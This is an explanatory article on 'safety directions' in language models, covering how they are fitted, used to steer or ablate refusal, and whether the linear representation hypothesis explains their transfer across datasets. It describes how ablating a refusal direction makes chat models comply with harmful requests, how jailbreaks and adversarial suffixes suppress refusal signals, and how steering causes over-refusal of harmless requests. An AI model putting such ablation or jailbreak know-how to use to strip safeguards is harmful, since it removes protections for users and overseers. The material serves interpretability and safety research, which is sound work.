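# Is safety represented linearly in language models, and does that explain why a safety direction transfers across datasets?

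## What is a safety direction, and how is one found and used?

A safety direction is a fixed direction in a language model's internal vector space, fitted so that inputs the model ought to refuse lie further along it than inputs it ought to answer. Researchers use it to score a request by measuring how far the request's internal vector extends along it. They also change the model's behavior by pushing the vector further along the direction, which tends to make the model refuse, or by removing the vector's component along it, which tends to make the model comply. Both uses take a few lines of arithmetic and at most a few hundred example prompts, which explains much of their appeal. The linear representation hypothesis, a conjecture that models encode many concepts as directions of this kind, motivates both uses.

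### From a prompt to a vector

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network, the MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work on a token's vector x as two additions (slightly simplified here):

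x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors before it)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Both components add their output to the vector they receive instead of overwriting it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that this is why researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, two models that take images as well as text, each activation has 5,120 numbers. Because layers add to the sum, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 15 reaches all the later layers unless one of them happens to cancel it.

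Most studies take the activation of the last token. Chat models wrap each request in a template, and the last token of that template comes just before the answer. At that position, the model can attend to the whole request.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help building a bomb. Researchers usually detect refusals by searching the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues point out that this method does not measure whether an answer is coherent or harmful, and they used a second model to assess harmfulness separately.

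Multimodal models usually keep a text model as their backbone. An encoder turns the image into vectors, and a connector maps those into vectors of the same length as the backbone's word vectors, so the backbone processes them like extra tokens. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the LLaVA models that much later safety work studies, used the ready-made image encoder CLIP and a single trainable matrix as the connector. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), developers usually fit the connector alone on captioned images first, then tune the system on instructions that come with pictures. Little of this training concerns safety, and D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) observe in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that such models typically inherit their safety from the backbone. Because words and images end up in the same residual stream, a researcher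 can apply a direction fitted on text to a request that includes a picture, but the design doesn't guarantee that the direction will separate the same things there.

### Fitting a direction and reading it

The commonest recipe is the difference in means. Take a set of unsafe prompts and a set of safe ones, run the model on both, and record the activation at one layer and one token position. Let u be the average over the unsafe prompts and s the average over the safe ones. Then

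r = u − s

d = r / |r|

where |r| is the length of r. The vector r runs from the safe average to the unsafe one, and d is the same direction scaled to length 1. The sign is a convention, and papers differ: the vector in Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, points towards "safe".

Arditi and colleagues computed r from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at every layer and at every template token after the instruction. They tested each candidate direction on another 32 prompts of each kind and kept the one that best switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little. They therefore chose the direction partly for its effect on behaviour, which matters when interpreting a paper's claim that its direction controls refusal.

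Other groups build the direction differently. D'Incà and colleagues, and Zhang, Li and colleagues in *MMAligner* (2026), drop the unsafe prompts that the model answered, so that their directions contrast refused requests with answered ones. *HARC* (2026), a defence that uses 300 prompts of each kind, fits two directions. The harmfulness direction comes from activations at the last token of the user's instruction and tracks whether the model represents the request as harmful. The refusal direction comes from activations at a template token after the instruction and tracks or controls whether the model refuses. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) counts 14 adjustable settings in building and applying a steering vector, so two papers that both report "the" safety direction of a model may well be reporting different vectors.

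To score a new activation h, project it onto d:

score(h) = h · d

The dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products. A higher score puts the input further towards "unsafe". For comparing two directions with each other the usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. High dimensions change what counts as a large value. Two directions drawn at random among 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.014 in size, so 0.3 would already be a marked resemblance. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared directions from LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B at three depths and found cosines of 0.04 at most. When the researchers carried a direction from one model to the other, it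 recovered essentially no refusal. Transfer, in the sense that concerns safety directions, happens between datasets within one model.

A linear probe turns a score into a verdict. It has a weight vector w and a threshold t, and it flags an input as unsafe when

w · h > t

Training a probe, usually by logistic regression, finds the w and t that best fit labelled examples. Projecting onto d and applying a threshold is a special case in which the class averages determine the weights. D'Incà and colleagues set the threshold halfway between the scores of the two averages, which is equivalent to assigning each activation to the class with the nearer average. The weights of a trained probe can also be used as a steering direction.

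With 5,120 numbers per activation and 256 training prompts, there is almost always a w that separates a probe's training set perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled, so only accuracy on held-out prompts is informative. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025), for example, uses held-out probe accuracy to measure how linearly a model encodes a concept.

### Changing the model's behaviour

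Activation steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

The sign of α sets whether the activation moves towards "unsafe, refuse" (positive) or away from it (negative), and the size of α sets how far. Arditi and colleagues add the full vector r at a single layer, for all tokens. This is equivalent to setting α to |r|, and it moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one.

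Steering offers another way to set a threshold. For each of 20 harmless prompts, Zhang and colleagues searched for the smallest push along d that made the model refuse. They used the median of those pushes to estimate the refusal boundary, the position along d beyond which the model tends to refuse. This boundary can differ from a probe's threshold, which marks where the labels change rather than where the model's behaviour does.

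Directional ablation removes the component along d altogether:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Arditi and colleagues ablate d at every layer and every token, so that no later layer can write the component back in. Adding d tests whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, while ablating it tests whether the model relies on it to refuse.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and four prompts gave the following invented values.

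| Prompt | Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I bake bread? | safe | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Name two French rivers. | safe | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| How do I build a pipe bomb? | unsafe | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| Write a threat to my neighbour. | unsafe | (6, 4) | 6.8 |

The safe average is (2, 1) and the unsafe average is (5, 5). Their difference r is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d is (0.6, 0.8). We use d to calculate the scores in the table. For example, bread scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The two averages score 2 and 7, so the midpoint threshold is 4.5.

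A new prompt, "How do I kill a Python process?", has activation (4, 2). Its score is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4.0, just under the threshold, so the probe correctly classifies it as safe. Steering with α = 2 changes the activation to (5.2, 3.6), which scores 6.0. If the refusal boundary is also 4.5, the model now refuses a harmless programming question. Researchers call this over-refusal, and it is a standing drawback of steering every input by the same amount. Ablation would instead change (4, 2) to (1.6, −1.2), which scores 0. That is below the average score for harmless prompts, so ablation does more than make a prompt look like a typical harmless one.

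Cosine similarity with d can rank activations differently from their scores. In this example, the cosine is 0.98 for the bread activation and only 0.94 for the threat, even though the threat scores three times as high. This happens because cosine ignores length, and all four activations point in roughly the same direction from the origin. If we first subtract the midpoint of the two averages from each activation, the cosine becomes negative for bread and positive for the threat.

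### Judging how well a direction separates

Accuracy is the share of inputs on the correct side of a chosen threshold. AUC (AUROC in some papers) doesn't require a threshold and is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. In the example, the unsafe prompt scores higher in all four unsafe–safe pairs, so the AUC is 1.

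AUC and accuracy can differ widely on new data. If every score in a second dataset is 3 points lower, perhaps because its prompts are longer or come with an image, the unsafe prompts score 4.2 and 3.8 and the safe ones −0.8 and −1.2. AUC is still 1, but accuracy at the old threshold of 4.5 drops to 50% because the probe classifies every prompt as safe. If a paper reports only AUC, a direction can appear to transfer perfectly even though a filter that uses it with the old threshold would let every harmful request through. Accuracy can also mislead when one class is rare. If 95 out of 100 prompts are harmless, a probe that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

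A high AUC may also be easy to achieve. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* tracked how well harmful prompts could be distinguished from Alpaca's harmless ones over the training of OLMo, an open language model. AUC was already around 0.9 or higher near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing. According to the post, this is probably because a few telltale tokens are enough to separate the two sets.

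### The recurring datasets

What a direction picks up depends on the prompts behind it, and the same few collections keep returning:

- AdvBench: several hundred short, openly harmful instructions.
- HarmBench: harmful requests with a standard procedure for judging whether the model complied, made for comparing attacks and defences.
- Alpaca: everyday instructions on all sorts of topics, which safety researchers use as the harmless set.
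- XSTest: harmless prompts that sound dangerous, plus some unsafe ones for contrast.
- OR-Bench: a much larger collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, made to measure over-refusal.
- MM-SafetyBench: harmful requests in 13 scenarios, paired with generated pictures, with images of written words, or with both combined.
- FigStep: harmful instructions drawn as text inside an image, so that the typed part of the request looks innocent.

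AdvBench prompts are easy to separate from Alpaca prompts because the two sets differ in subject and tone as well as in harm. In XSTest and OR-Bench, the harmful and harmless prompts differ much less in subject and tone.

### The puzzle

Directions fitted on these small sets often work on other data too. Arditi and colleagues kept their fitting prompts out of their evaluation sets, and their directions still controlled refusal there. D'Incà and colleagues fitted theirs on text alone and raised refusal of unsafe images and videos. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, fitted a direction on just 50 harmful requests that a model had answered and 50 that it had refused, all from one dataset, and reused it on several others. When they fitted the direction separately on three datasets, the results had pairwise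 cosines above 0.7 in the model they tested, much higher than random vectors would typically have.

Papers on steering commonly cite linear representation as the reason such methods work. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* states that steering "rests on" the hypothesis, *HARC* presents linear encoding as the property that "enables" it, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) starts from the same assumption. Linearity explains why adding a vector might have a sensible effect, but it is less clear that it explains transfer. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, come nearest to an explicit explanation, though for languages rather than datasets. They attribute the transfer of refusal directions between languages to the directions being parallel. But linearity alone does not make directions parallel. In the two-dimensional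 example, harm lay along (3, 4). A second dataset could have its safe and unsafe prompts separated just as neatly along (4, −3), which is at right angles to it. Both datasets would be linear, but the direction from the first would give the second's safe and unsafe prompts the same average score.

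## What exactly does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

The hypothesis grew out of an observation about word vectors. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, working with an early type of neural language model, found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". If this pattern held generally, adding the same vector to any masculine word would give its feminine counterpart. The pattern was uneven from the start. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that word vectors from a system called GloVe solved 75% of one set of analogy problems but fewer than 30% of a larger set.

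The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. This modern wording comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by Elhage and colleagues. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by 2022, including a 1976 study of how people picture numbers, and 612 by December 2025.

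The linear representation hypothesis can mean that every feature is a direction (the strong version) or that some features are (the weak version). The strong version is false, as the weekday circles described below show. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because finding features that aren't directions doesn't rule out that others are. Neither version helps much with safety, where the question is about a single concept in a specific part of a specific model.

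### Three senses of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the idea its best-known formal treatment. They study the last step of a language model. The model has turned the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and it holds an output vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability that y comes next is proportional to

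exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

A concept, for them, is anything that can vary on its own, such as gender or language. They pin it down with pairs of words that differ in nothing else, such as king/queen and man/woman. "Linear" can then mean three things:

- Subspace: the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on all point the same way.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept's probability from λ(x).
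- Intervention: adding a suitable vector to λ(x) changes this concept in the output and leaves the others alone.

The subspace version of the hypothesis implies the measurement version. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). If every such difference is a positive multiple of one vector g, the log-odds for every pair are a positive multiple of λ(x) · g, so g works as a probe for all of them. A probe trained on examples may differ from g. Park and colleagues note that if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up gender, whereas the g for French would not.

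The best vector for reading a concept is not necessarily the best one for changing it. To change gender without changing language, the added vector must have a positive dot product with the gender direction and a zero dot product with the language direction. If the gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1), adding (1, 0) raises both gender and language, while adding (1, −1) raises only gender.

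Safety concepts are hard to define this way because few pairs of words or prompts differ only in harmfulness. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definitions to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal".

### Why cosine depends on the coordinates

Training constrains only the products λ(x) · γ(y), so we can stretch one set of vectors and shrink the other to match without changing any probability. This can change the angles between vectors in the same set. The directions (3, 4) and (4, −3) from the earlier two-dimensional example are perpendicular. If we halve the second coordinate of every activation and double the weights that multiply it, the model's outputs stay the same, but the cosine between the two directions rises from 0 to 0.58.

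Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, that reflects meaning. They require concepts that can vary independently to be at right angles. Under some further assumptions this leads to

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Directions in which word vectors vary a lot count for less. Under this product the vectors for reading and for changing a concept coincide, which unites the three senses.

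Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, and for 26 of them the word pairs lined up far better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the gender vector to the context "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. The right angles between concept vectors are weaker evidence, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that they appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. This objection doesn't undermine the alignment of word pairs, which Park and colleagues compared with that of random pairs.

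All of this concerns the final layer, but researchers usually fit safety directions in the middle of the model. Lee and colleagues call it an open problem that the theory covers the last layer while experiments find the clearest linear structure in intermediate ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the problem with cosine similarity also depends on where in the model one measures it. Inside an attention head, one can rescale the query and key vectors without affecting the output, so the angles between them reveal little about what the model computes. That rescaling doesn't change the residual stream, so it doesn't invalidate cosines between safety directions there. Comparing a probe's weights with a steering vector still depends on the choice of geometry, and steering with those weights also depends on the choice of scale.

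### Four claims that are easy to run together

Papers on safety directions appeal to "linearity" for at least four different claims:

- (a) Separation: in one dataset, a linear classifier separates unsafe inputs from safe ones.
- (b) A single direction: in that dataset, the concept shifts activations along one direction.
- (c) Control: moving activations along that direction changes the model's behaviour.
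- (d) Constancy: the same direction serves in every context.

A linear probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts even when harm is represented along several directions. Suppose harmless prompts sit at (0, 0, 0), and requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm sit at (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5). A probe that adds the three coordinates and applies a threshold of 2.5 separates the two groups perfectly, but its direction is only the average of three perpendicular harm directions.

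Encoding a concept also doesn't give control, because a model may hold information that it doesn't use for the task at hand. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in calendar order, in a plane rather than along a line, but solved only 8 of 49 problems like "two days from Monday".

Finally, control in one dataset doesn't imply constancy across datasets. In the earlier example, harm lies along (3, 4) in the first dataset and along (4, −3), at right angles to it, in the second. If the later layers refuse inputs from each dataset that score high along its own direction, then separation, a single direction and control all hold perfectly within each dataset. But pushing along (3, 4) doesn't change the model's answers on the second dataset.

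Something similar happens in OthelloGPT, a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, probes trained to tell black pieces from white were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. It follows that "black" has one direction when Black is to move and the opposite direction when White is. A direction fitted only on Black's turns would separate the colors very well on those turns but fail completely on White's.

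Even if claims (a) to (c) hold in every dataset anyone tries, they imply only that each dataset has a direction, which could differ between datasets. Constancy is the further claim that all datasets share one direction. Experiments on one dataset at a time can't establish constancy, however good their results.

### Why separating one dataset proves little

Separation is also the easiest of the four to obtain by accident. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, studied how many patterns a linear rule can separate. Take p points and consider all 2^p ways of labelling them "safe" or "unsafe". If the points have no special alignment, the number of labellings that a linear rule with N adjustable numbers can separate is

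2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

In *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, Orhan (2014) derives the count by adding one point at a time. The earlier example had four prompts in two dimensions, where a probe has two weights and a threshold. N is therefore 3, and the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two that fail group the bread recipe with the threat and the French rivers with the pipe bomb.

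Dividing the count by 2^p gives a share equal to the probability that p − 1 fair coin tosses produce at most N − 1 heads. A probe on 5,120-dimensional activations has N = 5,121.

| Number of prompts | Share of all labellings that a probe can separate |
|---|---|
| 256 | all |
| 9,000 | virtually all |
| 10,242 | exactly half |
| 12,000 | virtually none |

The first row is why a probe's training accuracy on 256 prompts is uninformative.

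The difference in means can also overfit, even though it doesn't search for the best fit. Suppose each of 256 activations consisted of 5,120 independent random numbers, and we called an arbitrary half of them unsafe. The two halves would score about nine standard deviations apart along the fitted direction, because each activation contributes slightly to its own class average and the effect adds up over so many dimensions. On new random vectors, accuracy would drop to 50%. The effect is milder for real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer directions.

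Researchers can test the probe on held-out prompts, and they can also repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels to check that held-out accuracy falls to chance. Neither control shows that the probe detects harm. If the unsafe prompts also differ from the safe ones in tone, held-out prompts from the same source will too, so a probe that detects tone could pass both controls.

Yao and colleagues make a similar point about claims that two sets of activations are "linearly equivalent". When the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are samples, some invertible linear map will generally match one set to the other exactly, whatever information they contain.

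### Why training might produce linear codes

Elhage and colleagues argue that linear encoding is useful because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a linearly encoded feature in a single step. They also describe superposition, in which a model represents far more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the rest. This causes a little interference, which is tolerable because only a few features are active in any one text.

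Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how far this can go. They write an activation as

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where z_i is the strength of feature i and a_i its direction. A probe b_i for feature i then reads

b_i · h = z_i (b_i · a_i) + the sum of z_j (b_i · a_j) over all other features j

and the second part is interference. If at most k of the m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes to read them all, and nearly that many are necessary. Storage can thus grow exponentially with dimension. A non-linear decoder would need only about k log(m/k), so encoding features linearly and being able to read them linearly are separate claims.

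Linear reading requires each probe to be nearly at right angles to the other features' directions, although those directions may strongly resemble one another. The other active features vary between datasets, and so does their interference with the probe. A probe can therefore make errors on new data even if the model encodes every feature linearly.

Superposition explains why directions would be useful but not why training would find them. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, address that with a simplified model in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine both the text and the next word. They give two arguments:

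1. If the odds the model has learned for a concept don't depend on the other concepts, the differences between word pairs must be parallel, apart from a part of the space that the argument leaves open.
2. Some contexts rule words out. To push a word's probability towards zero, training has to keep enlarging the relevant vectors. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then favours the direction that separates the alternatives by the widest margin, and that direction is the same for every word pair that differs in the concept.

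The proof of the second argument isolates one concept and simplifies the loss. In simulations with three to seven concepts, average cosines between differences for the same concept were between 0.97 and 1.00. In LLaMA-2, the average cosines for matching concepts were clearly higher than those for unrelated ones, but well below the simulated values.

This is the closest theory comes to deriving constancy, but the same paper shows that constancy can fail. If the model learns to predict from only two of three concepts, the direction for the second can stay the same whether or not the third is present but change with the first. Constancy therefore depends on which combinations of concepts the model learned to distinguish from its training data.

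Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, turn constancy into a matter of degree. They measure a concept's direction in two contexts, for instance square minus circle among red shapes and again among blue ones, and take the cosine. For a simple linear network they calculate where training ends up:

cosine = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Here ν_x and ν_y measure how strongly shape and colour interact, relative to the effect of shape alone, in the inputs and the training targets respectively. If either is zero, the direction becomes perfectly constant. If both are a quarter, the cosine levels off at 0.6. In the trained image network, the cosine also levelled off well below 1, so partial constancy may be the normal outcome of training rather than a sign that training stopped too early.

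Frequency in the training data also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and others in which models linearly encoded relations whose pairs often appeared together, such as countries and their capitals, but not relations whose pairs rarely did, such as companies and their chief executives. By analogy, a common type of harmful request might have a cleaner direction than a rare one, though nobody in this line of work has tested that.

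### Circles and other exceptions

The best-known exception is how models represent days of the week and months. Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that can't be split into independent one-dimensional parts, and found days and months arranged in circles. No single direction can represent a circle, because two points mirrored across a line get the same score along it. Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 arithmetic problems about weekdays and 125 of 144 about months, and it uses the circle to do so. When the researchers replaced the circular part of an early activation with the position of another day and set the rest to its average, the answer shifted almost as much as when they replaced the whole activation.

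Whether this counts against linearity depends on the definition. Engels and colleagues call the circles linear because they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear because that subspace has more than one dimension. Lee and colleagues list stranger cases, including numbers along a spiral. The equivalent dispute in safety is about refusal, which some researchers describe as a cone of directions rather than a single direction.

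Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the circle of weekdays encodes continuous time. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" lands slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that it might. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The circle thus carried a readable trace of the time of day that the model didn't use, another case in which information is encoded but doesn't control the output.

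Their test on ordinary web text bears more directly on constancy. Activations for the same weekday were scattered widely across contexts, by 0.65 of the circle's radius. The scatter fell to 0.23 once the researchers subtracted each context's average, so most of it came from the context moving all seven days together. The differences between days kept their direction even as the positions moved. If safety activations behave in the same way, unsafe examples of a new kind of prompt would still rank above safe ones, but the old threshold would no longer separate them.

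### Making "approximately linear" measurable

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that can turn out false. It requires a named model, layer, feature and distribution of inputs, together with an error measure and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights W and offset b satisfy

average error of (W h + b) ≤ ε

An experiment can refute the claim that "this model encodes harmfulness linearly at layer 15 on XSTest-like prompts, to within 5%", where the 5% is the rate of classification mistakes. If a non-linear probe does much better than a linear one, a direction captures only part of what the activations contain about harmfulness. To test whether the representation also controls the output, researchers must separately change the representation and check for the corresponding change in output.

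The natural measure of constancy is the cosine that Yang and colleagues use, which in their theory also predicts how well a probe transfers between contexts. It needs a baseline because sampling noise lowers it. If activations again have 5,120 independent noisy entries, and two datasets share exactly the same direction with class averages ten standard deviations apart, directions fitted on 128 prompts per class would have a cosine of only about 0.56. Splitting one dataset at random and comparing the directions from the two halves shows how much of the shortfall is noise. Without this check, we can't tell whether the cosines above 0.7 that Wei and colleagues found between three jailbreak datasets come from one shared direction measured imprecisely or from three different directions.

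## What evidence shows that harmfulness and refusal are encoded linearly?

The main evidence comes from interventions in which researchers fit a direction, change activations along it, and check whether the model starts or stops refusing. Most later work builds on experiments by Arditi and colleagues on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

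### Adding and removing a refusal direction

They fitted candidate directions using harmful prompts from AdvBench and two similar collections, then chose among them using prompts from HarmBench. They ran the main test on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories such as malware, fraud and harassment. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca throughout, so the experiment tested the direction on a new source only for harmful prompts.

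To compare the candidates quickly, the researchers measured the probability that the answer would begin with a typical refusal word, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They rejected any candidate whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only block the words that begin a refusal. The chosen layer ranged from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

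Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Ablating the direction reduced refusals in every model family. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier rated as safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse ordinary Alpaca requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

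Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient to cause refusal. The model would otherwise answer these requests, and only its activations change, so any refusal must come from that change. Ablating the direction tests whether it is necessary, using requests the model would otherwise refuse. If the model now answers, its refusal depended on the direction.

Although this direction is sufficient to trigger refusal, other vectors might be too. The evidence that it is necessary applies only to the conditions tested. With Llama-2's default system prompt, which spells out safety rules, the ablated 7B model gave harmful answers to 23% of HarmBench test requests, compared with 80% without that prompt. So something other than this direction can also support refusal in Llama-2. The same prompt made little difference to the ablated Qwen models.

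Ablation might also stop refusals by damaging the model, so its effect on other abilities matters. On standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the average loss was below 1%, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on school mathematics problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Some of its questions are about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse. An ablated Llama-3 8B could still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to repeat the sentence, so ablation hadn't stopped refusals merely by blocking their wording.

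This is strong evidence for control, claim (c) in the previous section. It is weaker evidence for (b), a single direction, because a difference in means always produces one vector, even if the concept is spread over several, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues. The evidence for (d), constancy, is encouraging but modest. The direction worked on harmful requests from a new source, but these were mostly as blunt as the requests used to fit it.

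It also remained unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues called it a refusal direction because of its effect, but acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Their data couldn't show which, because the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones, and the researchers filtered the exceptions out of their validation and test sets.

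### Telling harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used those exceptions to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They had noticed that refusal depends heavily on the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms there, after the model has processed the whole request. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the template.

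One study compared a model's activations at two positions, the end of the instruction and the end of the chat template that follows it. At each position, the study computed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the end of the template the pattern reversed, and activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer.

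Zhao and colleagues took the difference between the cluster centres at the first position as a harmfulness direction, and compared it with the refusal direction from the second. Adding either one made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't distinguish them. The researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different outputs. They described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. Their conference slides give these examples:

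| Request in the question | Answer without steering | Answer after steering with the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse in ordinary use but answer "Certainly" when asked whether something is harmful, so the direction can't simply favour negative words. The refusal direction might, since adding it changes the answer about the bomb to "No", which literally means that making a bomb is harmless.

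A reader of the LessWrong version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, because a model that truly refused wouldn't answer the question at all. One of the researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction may work at a shallow level by eliciting words that express refusal. This narrows claim (c), since the experiments show only that the direction controls refusal-like wording. Most studies also count such wording as refusal.

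When a model answers a harmful request, its activations may still encode the harm even though the refusal signal is missing. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weak across jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some types of jailbreak. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a similar split between the two signals for requests in other languages. The split isn't universal, though, since *HARC* describes jailbreaks as suppressing both signals before the answer begins.

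The distinction between harmfulness and refusal may also explain an older disagreement about adversarial suffixes, which are strings of near-gibberish optimised to defeat refusal. Arditi and colleagues appended one to harmful requests for Qwen 1.8B. Activation along their direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, but it stayed high with random suffixes of the same length. Earlier work by Andy Zou and others had found that such suffixes hardly altered a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if Arditi's group measured refusal and Zou's measured harmfulness.

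The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on which tokens they are measured at. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1, but they took the two directions from different tokens, whose activations may differ for many reasons. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured both directions at the same final token in five newer models. They found cosines of 0.69 to 0.86 between the direction from harmless to harmful requests and the direction from answered to refused harmful requests. This fits Zhao and colleagues' account if activations at the final token mostly reflect whether the model will refuse, whichever labels are used. It also means that labelling prompts by harmfulness instead of refusal isn't enough to obtain a harmfulness direction, and that the choice of token may matter more.

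### Why "safety" is ambiguous

Suppose an activation had two coordinates, one for harm and one for refusal, each either 0 or 1. Harmful requests that the model refuses are at (1, 1), and harmless requests that it answers are at (0, 0). A safety direction fitted on these two groups points along (1, 1), halfway between the harm and refusal axes.

A successful jailbreak is at (1, 0), and a harmless question that the model wrongly refuses is at (0, 1). Both score 0.71 along the fitted direction, exactly at the midpoint threshold, so the direction can't distinguish them, even though the model should refuse the jailbreak and answer the question. The direction would still have perfect accuracy on the data used to fit it.

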